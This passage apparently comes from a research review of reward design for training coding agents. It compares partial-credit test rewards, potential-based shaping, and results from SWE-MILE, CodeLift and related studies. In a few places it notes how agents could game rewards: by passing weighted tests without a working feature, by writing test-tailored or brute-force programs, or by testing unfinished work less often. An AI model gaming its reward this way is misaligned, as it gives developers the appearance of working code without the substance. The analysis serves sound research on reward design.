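A weighted sum gives a test the same value whichever other tests pass. This is sometimes wrong, because one result can mean little without another. For example, passing a test of an invoice's total shows little if the program has loaded the wrong customer's orders.

Hu and colleagues handle such cases with prerequisites. Their potential divides a task into stages, each with a weight and a score between 0 and 1. A stage's credit is the lowest score among itself and all the stages it depends on, directly or indirectly. In their data-warehouse task, the stage that links tables depends on the stages that build the fact table and the dimension tables (which hold the categories used to describe the facts). If the fact table is half right, the linking stage can earn at most half its credit, and totals computed from an entirely wrong fact table earn nothing.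 The potential still depends only on the current files, so the invariance proof covers it.

The same rule would work for unit tests, and it could protect an important test without giving it a large weight. In the task with 204 tests, a developer could make the login test a prerequisite for all four fail-to-pass tests. An agent that made all four pass but broke the login test would then earn nothing for the fixes. Under *SWE-MILE*'s potential, the same patch scores about 0.90.

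However, prerequisites increase the drop in potential from temporary damage. If the agent has fixed all four tests and then breaks the login for a few turns while refactoring, the potential falls by the full value of the four fixes until the login works again. Credit rules based on an edit's immediate effect would strongly discourage that refactoring.

Hu and colleagues know the prerequisites because they generate each task from a graph of its stages. An ordinary repository has no such graph, but a developer could write prerequisites for a few critical tests by hand, or guess them from which functions call which. A wrong guess withholds credit for real progress, so a short list of obvious prerequisites is probably safer than a complete one.

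Hu and colleagues also check whether each part of the score measures what it should. They take a finished solution, damage the feature behind one part of the score, and require that part's value to fall. This check would be useful for any weighted test suite, because if a heavily weighted test passes even when its feature is broken, an agent can earn a large reward without making the feature work.

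### Hard tests and important tests

CodeLift and VeRPO both infer weights from how often attempts fail a test. The failure rate measures how hard the test is for the current model, which can differ a lot from how much failing it would harm users. In the pandas example, the function that other code may already rely on has the lowest weight of the three behaviours. With those weights, a patch that adds the warnings and corrects the list but breaks the function scores 0.75, more than patch B.

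A benchmark of infrastructure repairs shows the same problem with more data. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, asked AI agents to carry out jobs such as recovering a damaged database, then checked several aspects of the result. The agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of checks on whether the repair survived a restart or similar change, and 38.9% of checks on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. Each check has a weight of

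(1 − pass rate) + 0.1.

At these average pass rates, a cleanup check weighs 0.71 and a check on whether the system works weighs 0.19. Most operators would surely prefer a working service with some leftover files to a tidy one that is down. The weights suit a benchmark, which needs to separate strong agents from weak ones, but a training reward with the same weights would teach the agent to put cleanup ahead of a working system.

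CodeLift's zero weights are less of a problem than they first appear. If all eight final patches pass a vital security test, its weight can't affect how they compare. If one of the eight breaks it, the test gains weight. Suppose four rollouts solve an issue, three leave its fail-to-pass tests failing, and one fixes those tests but breaks the security test. Of these three patch groups, one fails the fail-to-pass tests and another fails the security test, so both kinds of test have a weight of 0.5. The patch that breaks security scores 0.5, the same as those that fixed nothing, whereas its plain pass fraction would be 203/204.

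But the patch would also score 0.5 if it broke all 200 old tests instead of one, because no other patch fails any of them and they would all fall into a single group. Grouping by results removes the effect of repeated tests, but eight patches are too few to distinguish 200 tests of one function from 200 tests of different functions. *SWE-MILE*'s potential, by contrast, falls further as a patch breaks more old tests.

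Zero weights matter more for unfinished code. The intermediate version in the aiohttp rollout scored 0 although it passed 63 of 66 tests, and a version that couldn't run would have scored the same. If every final patch passes the security test, CodeLift also ignores any earlier failure of that test in a rollout. This is reasonable only because the agent fixed the problem before submitting.

Weights also have no effect on behaviour that no test checks. One of GenProg's repairs stopped an attack on PHP, a programming language for websites, by disabling the replacement of single characters in text. The repaired program passed all its tests, although this basic feature no longer worked. Le Goues and colleagues consider such a loss acceptable as an emergency defence but potentially harmful elsewhere. A developer who knows that a feature is vital should therefore make sure it has a test before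 deciding how much weight to give it.

### Weights that change during training

CodeLift computes new weights every time an issue appears in a batch, so the same repository can score differently from one batch to the next. Xu and colleagues followed test groups with unchanged membership through three periods of training and made 11,216 comparisons between consecutive periods:

| Number of rollouts that passed the group | Average weight before | Average weight after |
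|---|---|---|
| Increased | 0.460 | 0.434 |
| Decreased | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Stayed the same | 0.347 | 0.361 |

In the first two rows, weight shifts towards whatever the model currently finds hard, as intended. In the third row, the weight rises slightly even though the number of successes is the same, because the weights for each issue must add up to 1 and the weights of other groups have changed.

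A change in test weights doesn't by itself break policy invariance, because CodeLift applies one set of weights to all the snapshots in a rollout and the potentials would still cancel. The problem is that the weights depend on how the rollout ends. Suppose an agent breaks a test on turn 60 that no other rollout breaks. The test gains weight, which raises the potential the repository had on turn 20, when the test still passed. The potential therefore lacks the independence from the agent's action that a baseline requires. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a rollout influences its own scoring rule. They treat the weights as fixed during the update and don't claim to optimise the success rate exactly.

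Computing the weights from the other seven rollouts would remove this dependence. But a test that only the eighth rollout breaks would then have zero weight, so the reward would not penalize that rollout for breaking it.

Gao and colleagues avoid both problems in their benchmark by computing the weights once, freezing them, and giving every check a weight of at least 0.1. Frozen weights suit a benchmark, where scores must stay comparable, but in training they become outdated as the model learns. A minimum weight for every test also restores much of the imbalance that weighting was meant to remove. With 200 old tests at 0.1 each and four unsolved tests at 1.1 each, the old tests hold 82% of the total weight. Applying the minimum to groups of tests, after merging those that always pass or fail together, would keep a small penalty for new regressions without letting the number of tests determine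 the score.

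## What training experiments have found

Researchers have compared partial credit with the all-pass reward in at least five training studies. The studies differ in what they reward and when, and only two of them reward changes in a potential:

| Study | Model | Training tasks | Partial credit | Rewards changes in a potential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-MILE* | Qwen3.5-9B | 1,952 Python issues | Tests and files, credited step by step and added to the all-pass reward | Yes |
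| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 264 synthetic tasks | Progress through a workflow, added to the all-pass reward | Yes, but not from unit tests |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,455 issues | Several forms of pass fraction, mostly replacing the all-pass reward | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 7,436 programming problems | Pass fraction of each complete program, alone or added to the all-pass reward | No |
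| *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* | Three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters | 3,521 programming problems | Final pass fraction, replacing the all-pass reward | No |

### Step-by-step credit for passing tests

The most direct evidence on a test-based potential comes from *SWE-MILE*. The evaluation used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and 731 issues from SWE-bench Pro, which more often require changes to several files. The scores are success rates in percent, averaged over four attempts per issue:

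| Training | Verified | Pro | Turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.6 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| GRPO with the all-pass reward | 58.2 | 33.9 | 113.5 |
| *SWE-MILE* without either potential | 59.4 | 34.7 | 115.5 |
| *SWE-MILE* without the test potential | 60.7 | 35.8 | 96.4 |
| *SWE-MILE* without the file potential | 62.0 | 38.0 | 87.3 |
| *SWE-MILE* without credit for later changes | 61.4 | 38.3 | 94.4 |
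| *SWE-MILE* | 63.8 | 39.3 | 81.8 |

The full method beats GRPO by 5.6 percentage points on Verified and 5.4 on Pro, but the two differ in more than the potentials. A closer control removes both potentials but keeps the RLOO advantages and the penalty for malformed tool calls. The full method beats this control by 4.4 points on Verified and 4.6 on Pro. Most of that gain comes from the test potential, which adds 2.6 and 3.3 points on its own, or 3.1 and 3.5 points when the file potential is already in use.

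Even this control isn't exact. If a rollout runs out of budget with every test passing, the control gives a flat reward of 0.6, while the full method gives less the longer the agent continued after solving the task. This mismatch may explain some of the difference in rollout length.

For issue fixing, *SWE-MILE* discards groups in which every rollout fails, although learning from such groups is the usual argument for partial credit. Its gain must therefore come from separating useful steps from harmful ones in groups with both successes and failures.

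Measuring tests during the rollout doesn't guarantee much improvement. *SWE-MILE* also evaluates two other methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, given the same intermediate test results and file records. Both treat points in different rollouts as the same state if the same number of tests in each class pass and the agent has seen the same files. GiGPO compares how well the rollouts went from that state onwards, and GraphGPO credits a step for bringing the agent closer to a successful state. On Verified they reached 58.4% and 59.9%, only 0.2 and 1.7 points above GRPO. *SWE-MILE* adapted both methods to software tasks, and another definition of a state might work better.

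Replacing the RLOO advantage with GRPO's lowered the success rate by only 1.1 points on each benchmark. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does little harm here because it doesn't affect the step credit.

The reported scores are the best among checkpoints evaluated every five updates. *SWE-MILE*'s timing statistics cover 9,600 rollouts, which would make 50 updates and so ten checkpoints. If chance moves each checkpoint's score by about a point, the best of ten will probably be a point or so too high. This inflates every method's score, especially for methods whose scores fluctuate most. The scores also have no error bars, so the 1.1-point difference between advantage formulas could easily be chance. The test potential's effect of about 3 points on both benchmarks is more convincing.

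Success rates rise and then fall as the weight on either potential increases, and large weights on the test potential do more harm. *SWE-MILE* suggests that overly strong signals suppress exploration. A more specific cause may be the way the credit rule penalizes temporary breakage. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, an edit that breaks every old test and is followed by a repair ten steps later would lose about 0.56. A successful rollout has an advantage of only 0.533 if half its group succeeds, so training would discourage the edit even though the task succeeded. The weight comparison uses the same two benchmarks as the main results, so the chosen weights may fit them slightly too well.

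*SWE-MILE* describes training the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 3,675 whole-repository tasks. Its score rose from 25.7 to 33.1 on NL2Repo-Bench, which has 104 such tasks, compared with 28.0 with GRPO. On the 50 tasks of Doc2Repo, it rose from 48.4 to 54.7, compared with 51.3 with GRPO. The agent also took fewer turns than the one trained with GRPO (90 versus 124 on NL2Repo-Bench).

All the step credit in these runs comes from tests, because *SWE-MILE* doesn't use the file potential for whole repositories. But no ablation separates the effect of this credit from that of the advantage formula. The comparison may also favour partial credit. If GRPO's final reward was pass-or-fail, as the general formula states, few rollouts would have passed all of the hundreds of tests, and GRPO would have had little to learn from. Because each step's reward is capped, the results also don't test rewards that are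 exact differences in a potential.

### Replacing the all-pass reward on software issues

Xu and colleagues tried the plain pass fraction as the only reward, and the model became worse than before training. They had decided in advance to stop any run whose validation score stayed below the starting model's for 30 consecutive updates. The runs with the plain pass fraction and with fixed difficulty weights both met this rule, and their last evaluations came at update 50. The other runs continued to update 200. These are their success rates in percent, averaged over eight attempts per issue:

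| Reward | Verified | Pro (266 Python issues) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.00 | 12.17 |
| All-pass reward | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Harmonic mean of the two classes of test | 34.45 | 16.92 |
| Harmonic mean with snapshots | 35.55 | 19.36 |
| VeRPO, adapted to repositories | 34.45 | 19.50 |
| CodeLift weights, final patch only | 35.83 | 19.88 |
| CodeLift | 38.30 | 20.16 |

Keeping the final potential could also lead to this collapse, because crediting the potential's total change to the whole rollout gives the same advantages as in this run. However, *SWE-MILE* and Hu and colleagues combine the potential with a larger reward for passing all tests, which this run lacked.

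Scoring the two classes of test separately avoided the collapse but brought no clear gain over the all-pass reward. CodeLift did better, probably because its weights give an agent little reward for just leaving working code alone. On average, 75.1% of its groups had rollouts with nonzero advantages, which provide a training signal, compared with 47.9% under the all-pass reward.

The ablation shows less clearly which part of CodeLift helps. Adding snapshots to its weights raised the success rate by 2.47 points on Verified but only 0.28 on Pro. Adding them to the harmonic mean raised it by 1.10 points on Verified and 2.44 on Pro. It is unclear why snapshots would help mainly on Verified with one scoring rule and mainly on Pro with the other.

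Chance differences between training runs could explain this, because Xu and colleagues trained each Qwen3 model once. Their 95% interval for CodeLift's gain over the all-pass reward on Verified is 2.10 to 5.28 points. The interval accounts for variation from the choice of issues, but not for variation between training runs.

The score also depends on when training stops. After update 180, the monitored score of the all-pass run moved between 30.4% and 35.0%, while CodeLift's stayed between 35.8% and 36.2%. Depending on the checkpoints, the gap could have been from 0.8 to 5.8 points. Xu and colleagues chose update 200 before training began, so they couldn't pick a favourable checkpoint afterwards. CodeLift's steadiness may be an advantage, since a developer can't always evaluate every checkpoint.

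A second experiment used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a stronger starting model, and 1,100 issues from another collection. With RLOO, the model trained with CodeLift solved 65.40% of Verified at least once in four attempts, compared with 63.20% for the all-pass reward. With GRPO, the scores were 65.80% for CodeLift and 61.36% for the all-pass reward. On Pro, neither reward changed the success rate much. The starting model succeeded in 34.59% of single attempts, compared with 34.30% after training with the all-pass reward and RLOO, and 35.95% after training with CodeLift.

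Late in training, CodeLift's rollouts had fewer and smaller drops in pass fraction than those of the all-pass run or the run without snapshots. But drops are measured only between the points where a rollout was divided into slices, and those points depend on when the agent runs its own tests. The slice data include 1,047 intermediate slices for CodeLift and 5,741 for the run without snapshots. CodeLift's agent may therefore have learned to break less code, or it may have tested its unfinished work less often. Penalties like the one in the aiohttp example would encourage less frequent testing.

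### Final pass fractions on programming problems

Programming problems allow a simpler test of the pass fraction, because the model writes one complete program and there is no existing code to break. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* compares the final pass fraction with the all-pass reward over 768 updates, with everything else held constant. The table gives the percentage of 403 test problems that each model solved in one attempt, and at least once in 16 attempts:

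| Model and method | One attempt, all-pass | One attempt, pass fraction | 16 attempts, all-pass | 16 attempts, pass fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass fraction sped up early learning under GRPO but didn't raise the final results. With 16 attempts, it did slightly worse in all four comparisons. The early advantage was weaker under RLOO, probably because GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences between failed programs. In the first comparison, the two rewards also led to nearly the same set of solved training problems. Of 3,521 problems, 52 were solved only under one reward and 45 only under the other.

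Two variations didn't help either. Giving hard tests more weight produced success rates of 40.4% in one attempt and 55.3% in 16 attempts. Using the pass fraction for the first third of training and the all-pass reward afterwards produced 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the all-pass reward throughout.

The pass fraction did distinguish failed programs. Of the groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three different values. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* reports an experiment on why this extra information didn't help, using 392 problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. For each problem, the researchers held out a correct program, made one small update from the failed programs, and measured whether the model became more likely to write the correct one. The probability hardly changed. When they added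 a rewritten correct program to the group, the same kind of update clearly raised the probability.

Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, then compared each failed program with the correct one. It labelled a program helpful if a small correction could fix it, and harmful if it used an unsuitable algorithm, was too slow or was tailored to the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), the update made at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely.

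In one problem, a program must compute, for every position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. One failed brute-force program used division on very large integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another failed program contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, although it was closer to a usable solution. The brute-force program had the higher pass fraction because most of the tests were small enough for it to finish.

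The 36.5% figure is good evidence that the pass fraction is often a poor measure of how close a program is to a solution. The 57.4% figure makes the reward look worse than it is, because a group counts even if the reward is wrong about only one program of each kind. A reward that was right about each program 80% of the time, independently, would still make both kinds of mistake in 45% of groups with five helpful and five harmful programs. The labels may also be too strict, since DeepSeek-R1 compared every program with a single reference solution, and a different algorithm can be a reasonable start.

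Wang and colleagues obtained a slightly more positive result when the model could make up to four attempts at each problem. They scored the complete program after every attempt. This rewards the level of the pass fraction, not its change, but it does give each attempt its own credit. Averaged over the five benchmarks in their ablation, the success rates were:

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Codeforces |
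|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the all-pass reward | 51.5 | 31.6 |
| Raw pass fraction alone | 50.7 | 29.4 |
| VeRPO's all-pass reward alone | 52.5 | 34.7 |
| Raw pass fraction added to VeRPO's all-pass reward | 53.1 | 35.8 |
| Full VeRPO | 55.0 | 40.4 |

VeRPO gives a larger all-pass reward to solutions that need fewer attempts, and it doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. These two changes alone account for 1.0 of the 1.6 points by which VeRPO's all-pass reward combined with the raw pass fraction beats ordinary GRPO. The raw fraction adds only about 0.5 points, while VeRPO's weights for difficulty and repeated tests add another 1.9. The raw fraction's small contribution agrees fairly well with the programming-problem experiments that found no lasting gain.

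### Rewarding progress through a workflow

Hu and colleagues tested a progress reward based on changes in a more reliable potential, which compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate results. They evaluated the model on 18 computing and mathematics tasks, with five rollouts each. The mean score, which gives partial credit, was 0.29 after training with the progress reward and 0.25 after training with a final-only reward, the same as for the untrained model. The share of tasks solved at least once was 0.11 with the progress reward and 0.06 with the final-only reward, a difference of one task.

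The reduction in compute was clearer. An update took 9.0 GPU-hours with the progress reward and 16.7 with the final-only reward. The system replaces groups whose rewards are all equal, so it has to generate many more rollouts when only complete success counts.

These results are encouraging for tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, but the evidence on completed tasks is weak. The progress reward directly encourages partial success, so a higher partial score is the least surprising result. Rewarding the level of the potential after each turn also gave a mean score of 0.29 and took 9.7 GPU-hours per update. Rewarding changes and rewarding the level therefore seem to differ little in mean score, although the two versions credited later results differently.

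### Why the results differ

Keeping the all-pass reward seems important when partial credit is crude. Wang and colleagues found that the raw pass fraction did worse than GRPO when used alone, but slightly better than the all-pass control when used with the all-pass reward. *SWE-MILE* also usually gives the final result much more weight than the step credit. CodeLift shows that a separate all-pass reward isn't essential if the partial score puts enough weight on unsolved behaviour.

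The timing of credit also matters. *SWE-MILE* can distinguish a useful fix from a later regression, which a final pass fraction can't. Removing its credit for later changes lowered the success rate by 2.4 points on Verified and 1.0 on Pro. Programming problems solved in one attempt can't use such credit because there are no intermediate versions to test.

The treatment of regressions probably explains why the plain pass fraction was harmless on most programming problems but caused a collapse on software issues. A model writing a program from scratch gets no reward for a blank answer. On a software issue, it gets most of the reward by leaving the code unchanged, and an edit can usually lose more reward than it can gain. The harmonic mean reduces that imbalance, and the run that used it didn't collapse.

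The usefulness of step-by-step credit also depends on what the tests check. In many programming problems, the tests run one function on different inputs, so a slow algorithm can pass most of them without being close to a solution. In a whole repository, different tests often check different functions, and each working function is a finished part of the task. Step-by-step credit should therefore be most useful for writing whole repositories. *SWE-MILE*'s results are consistent with this but don't establish it without an ablation.

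### The missing comparisons

None of the five studies compares, on the same coding agent, strict potential-based shaping, which subtracts the final potential at submission, with a version that keeps it. Such a comparison would show whether learning from groups in which every rollout fails is worth losing the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

A useful experiment would train the same agent in four ways: with the all-pass reward alone, with strict shaping, and with the final potential kept and credited either step by step or to the whole rollout. All four runs should use the same test potential, advantage formula and rule for rollouts that hit the limit. They should also keep groups in which every rollout fails, because dropping them would hide one of the main differences. A further run with *SWE-MILE*'s local credit rule would test whether counting only a small share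 of later changes works better than using the full return.

The experiment would need several training runs for each version. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.95 points, just small enough to distinguish a 2-point improvement from chance. The same design could compare the plain pass fraction with *SWE-MILE*'s separate terms for fixes and regressions. None of these studies has compared the two using the same step-by-step credit.

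It would also help to repeat the experiment with a much stronger model. The models in these studies are fairly small, while *SWE-MILE* lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on Verified and 79.2% on Pro. A model that already solves nearly every issue would need harder tasks before partial credit could make much difference. Long projects with many separate functions seem the most promising tasks to try.
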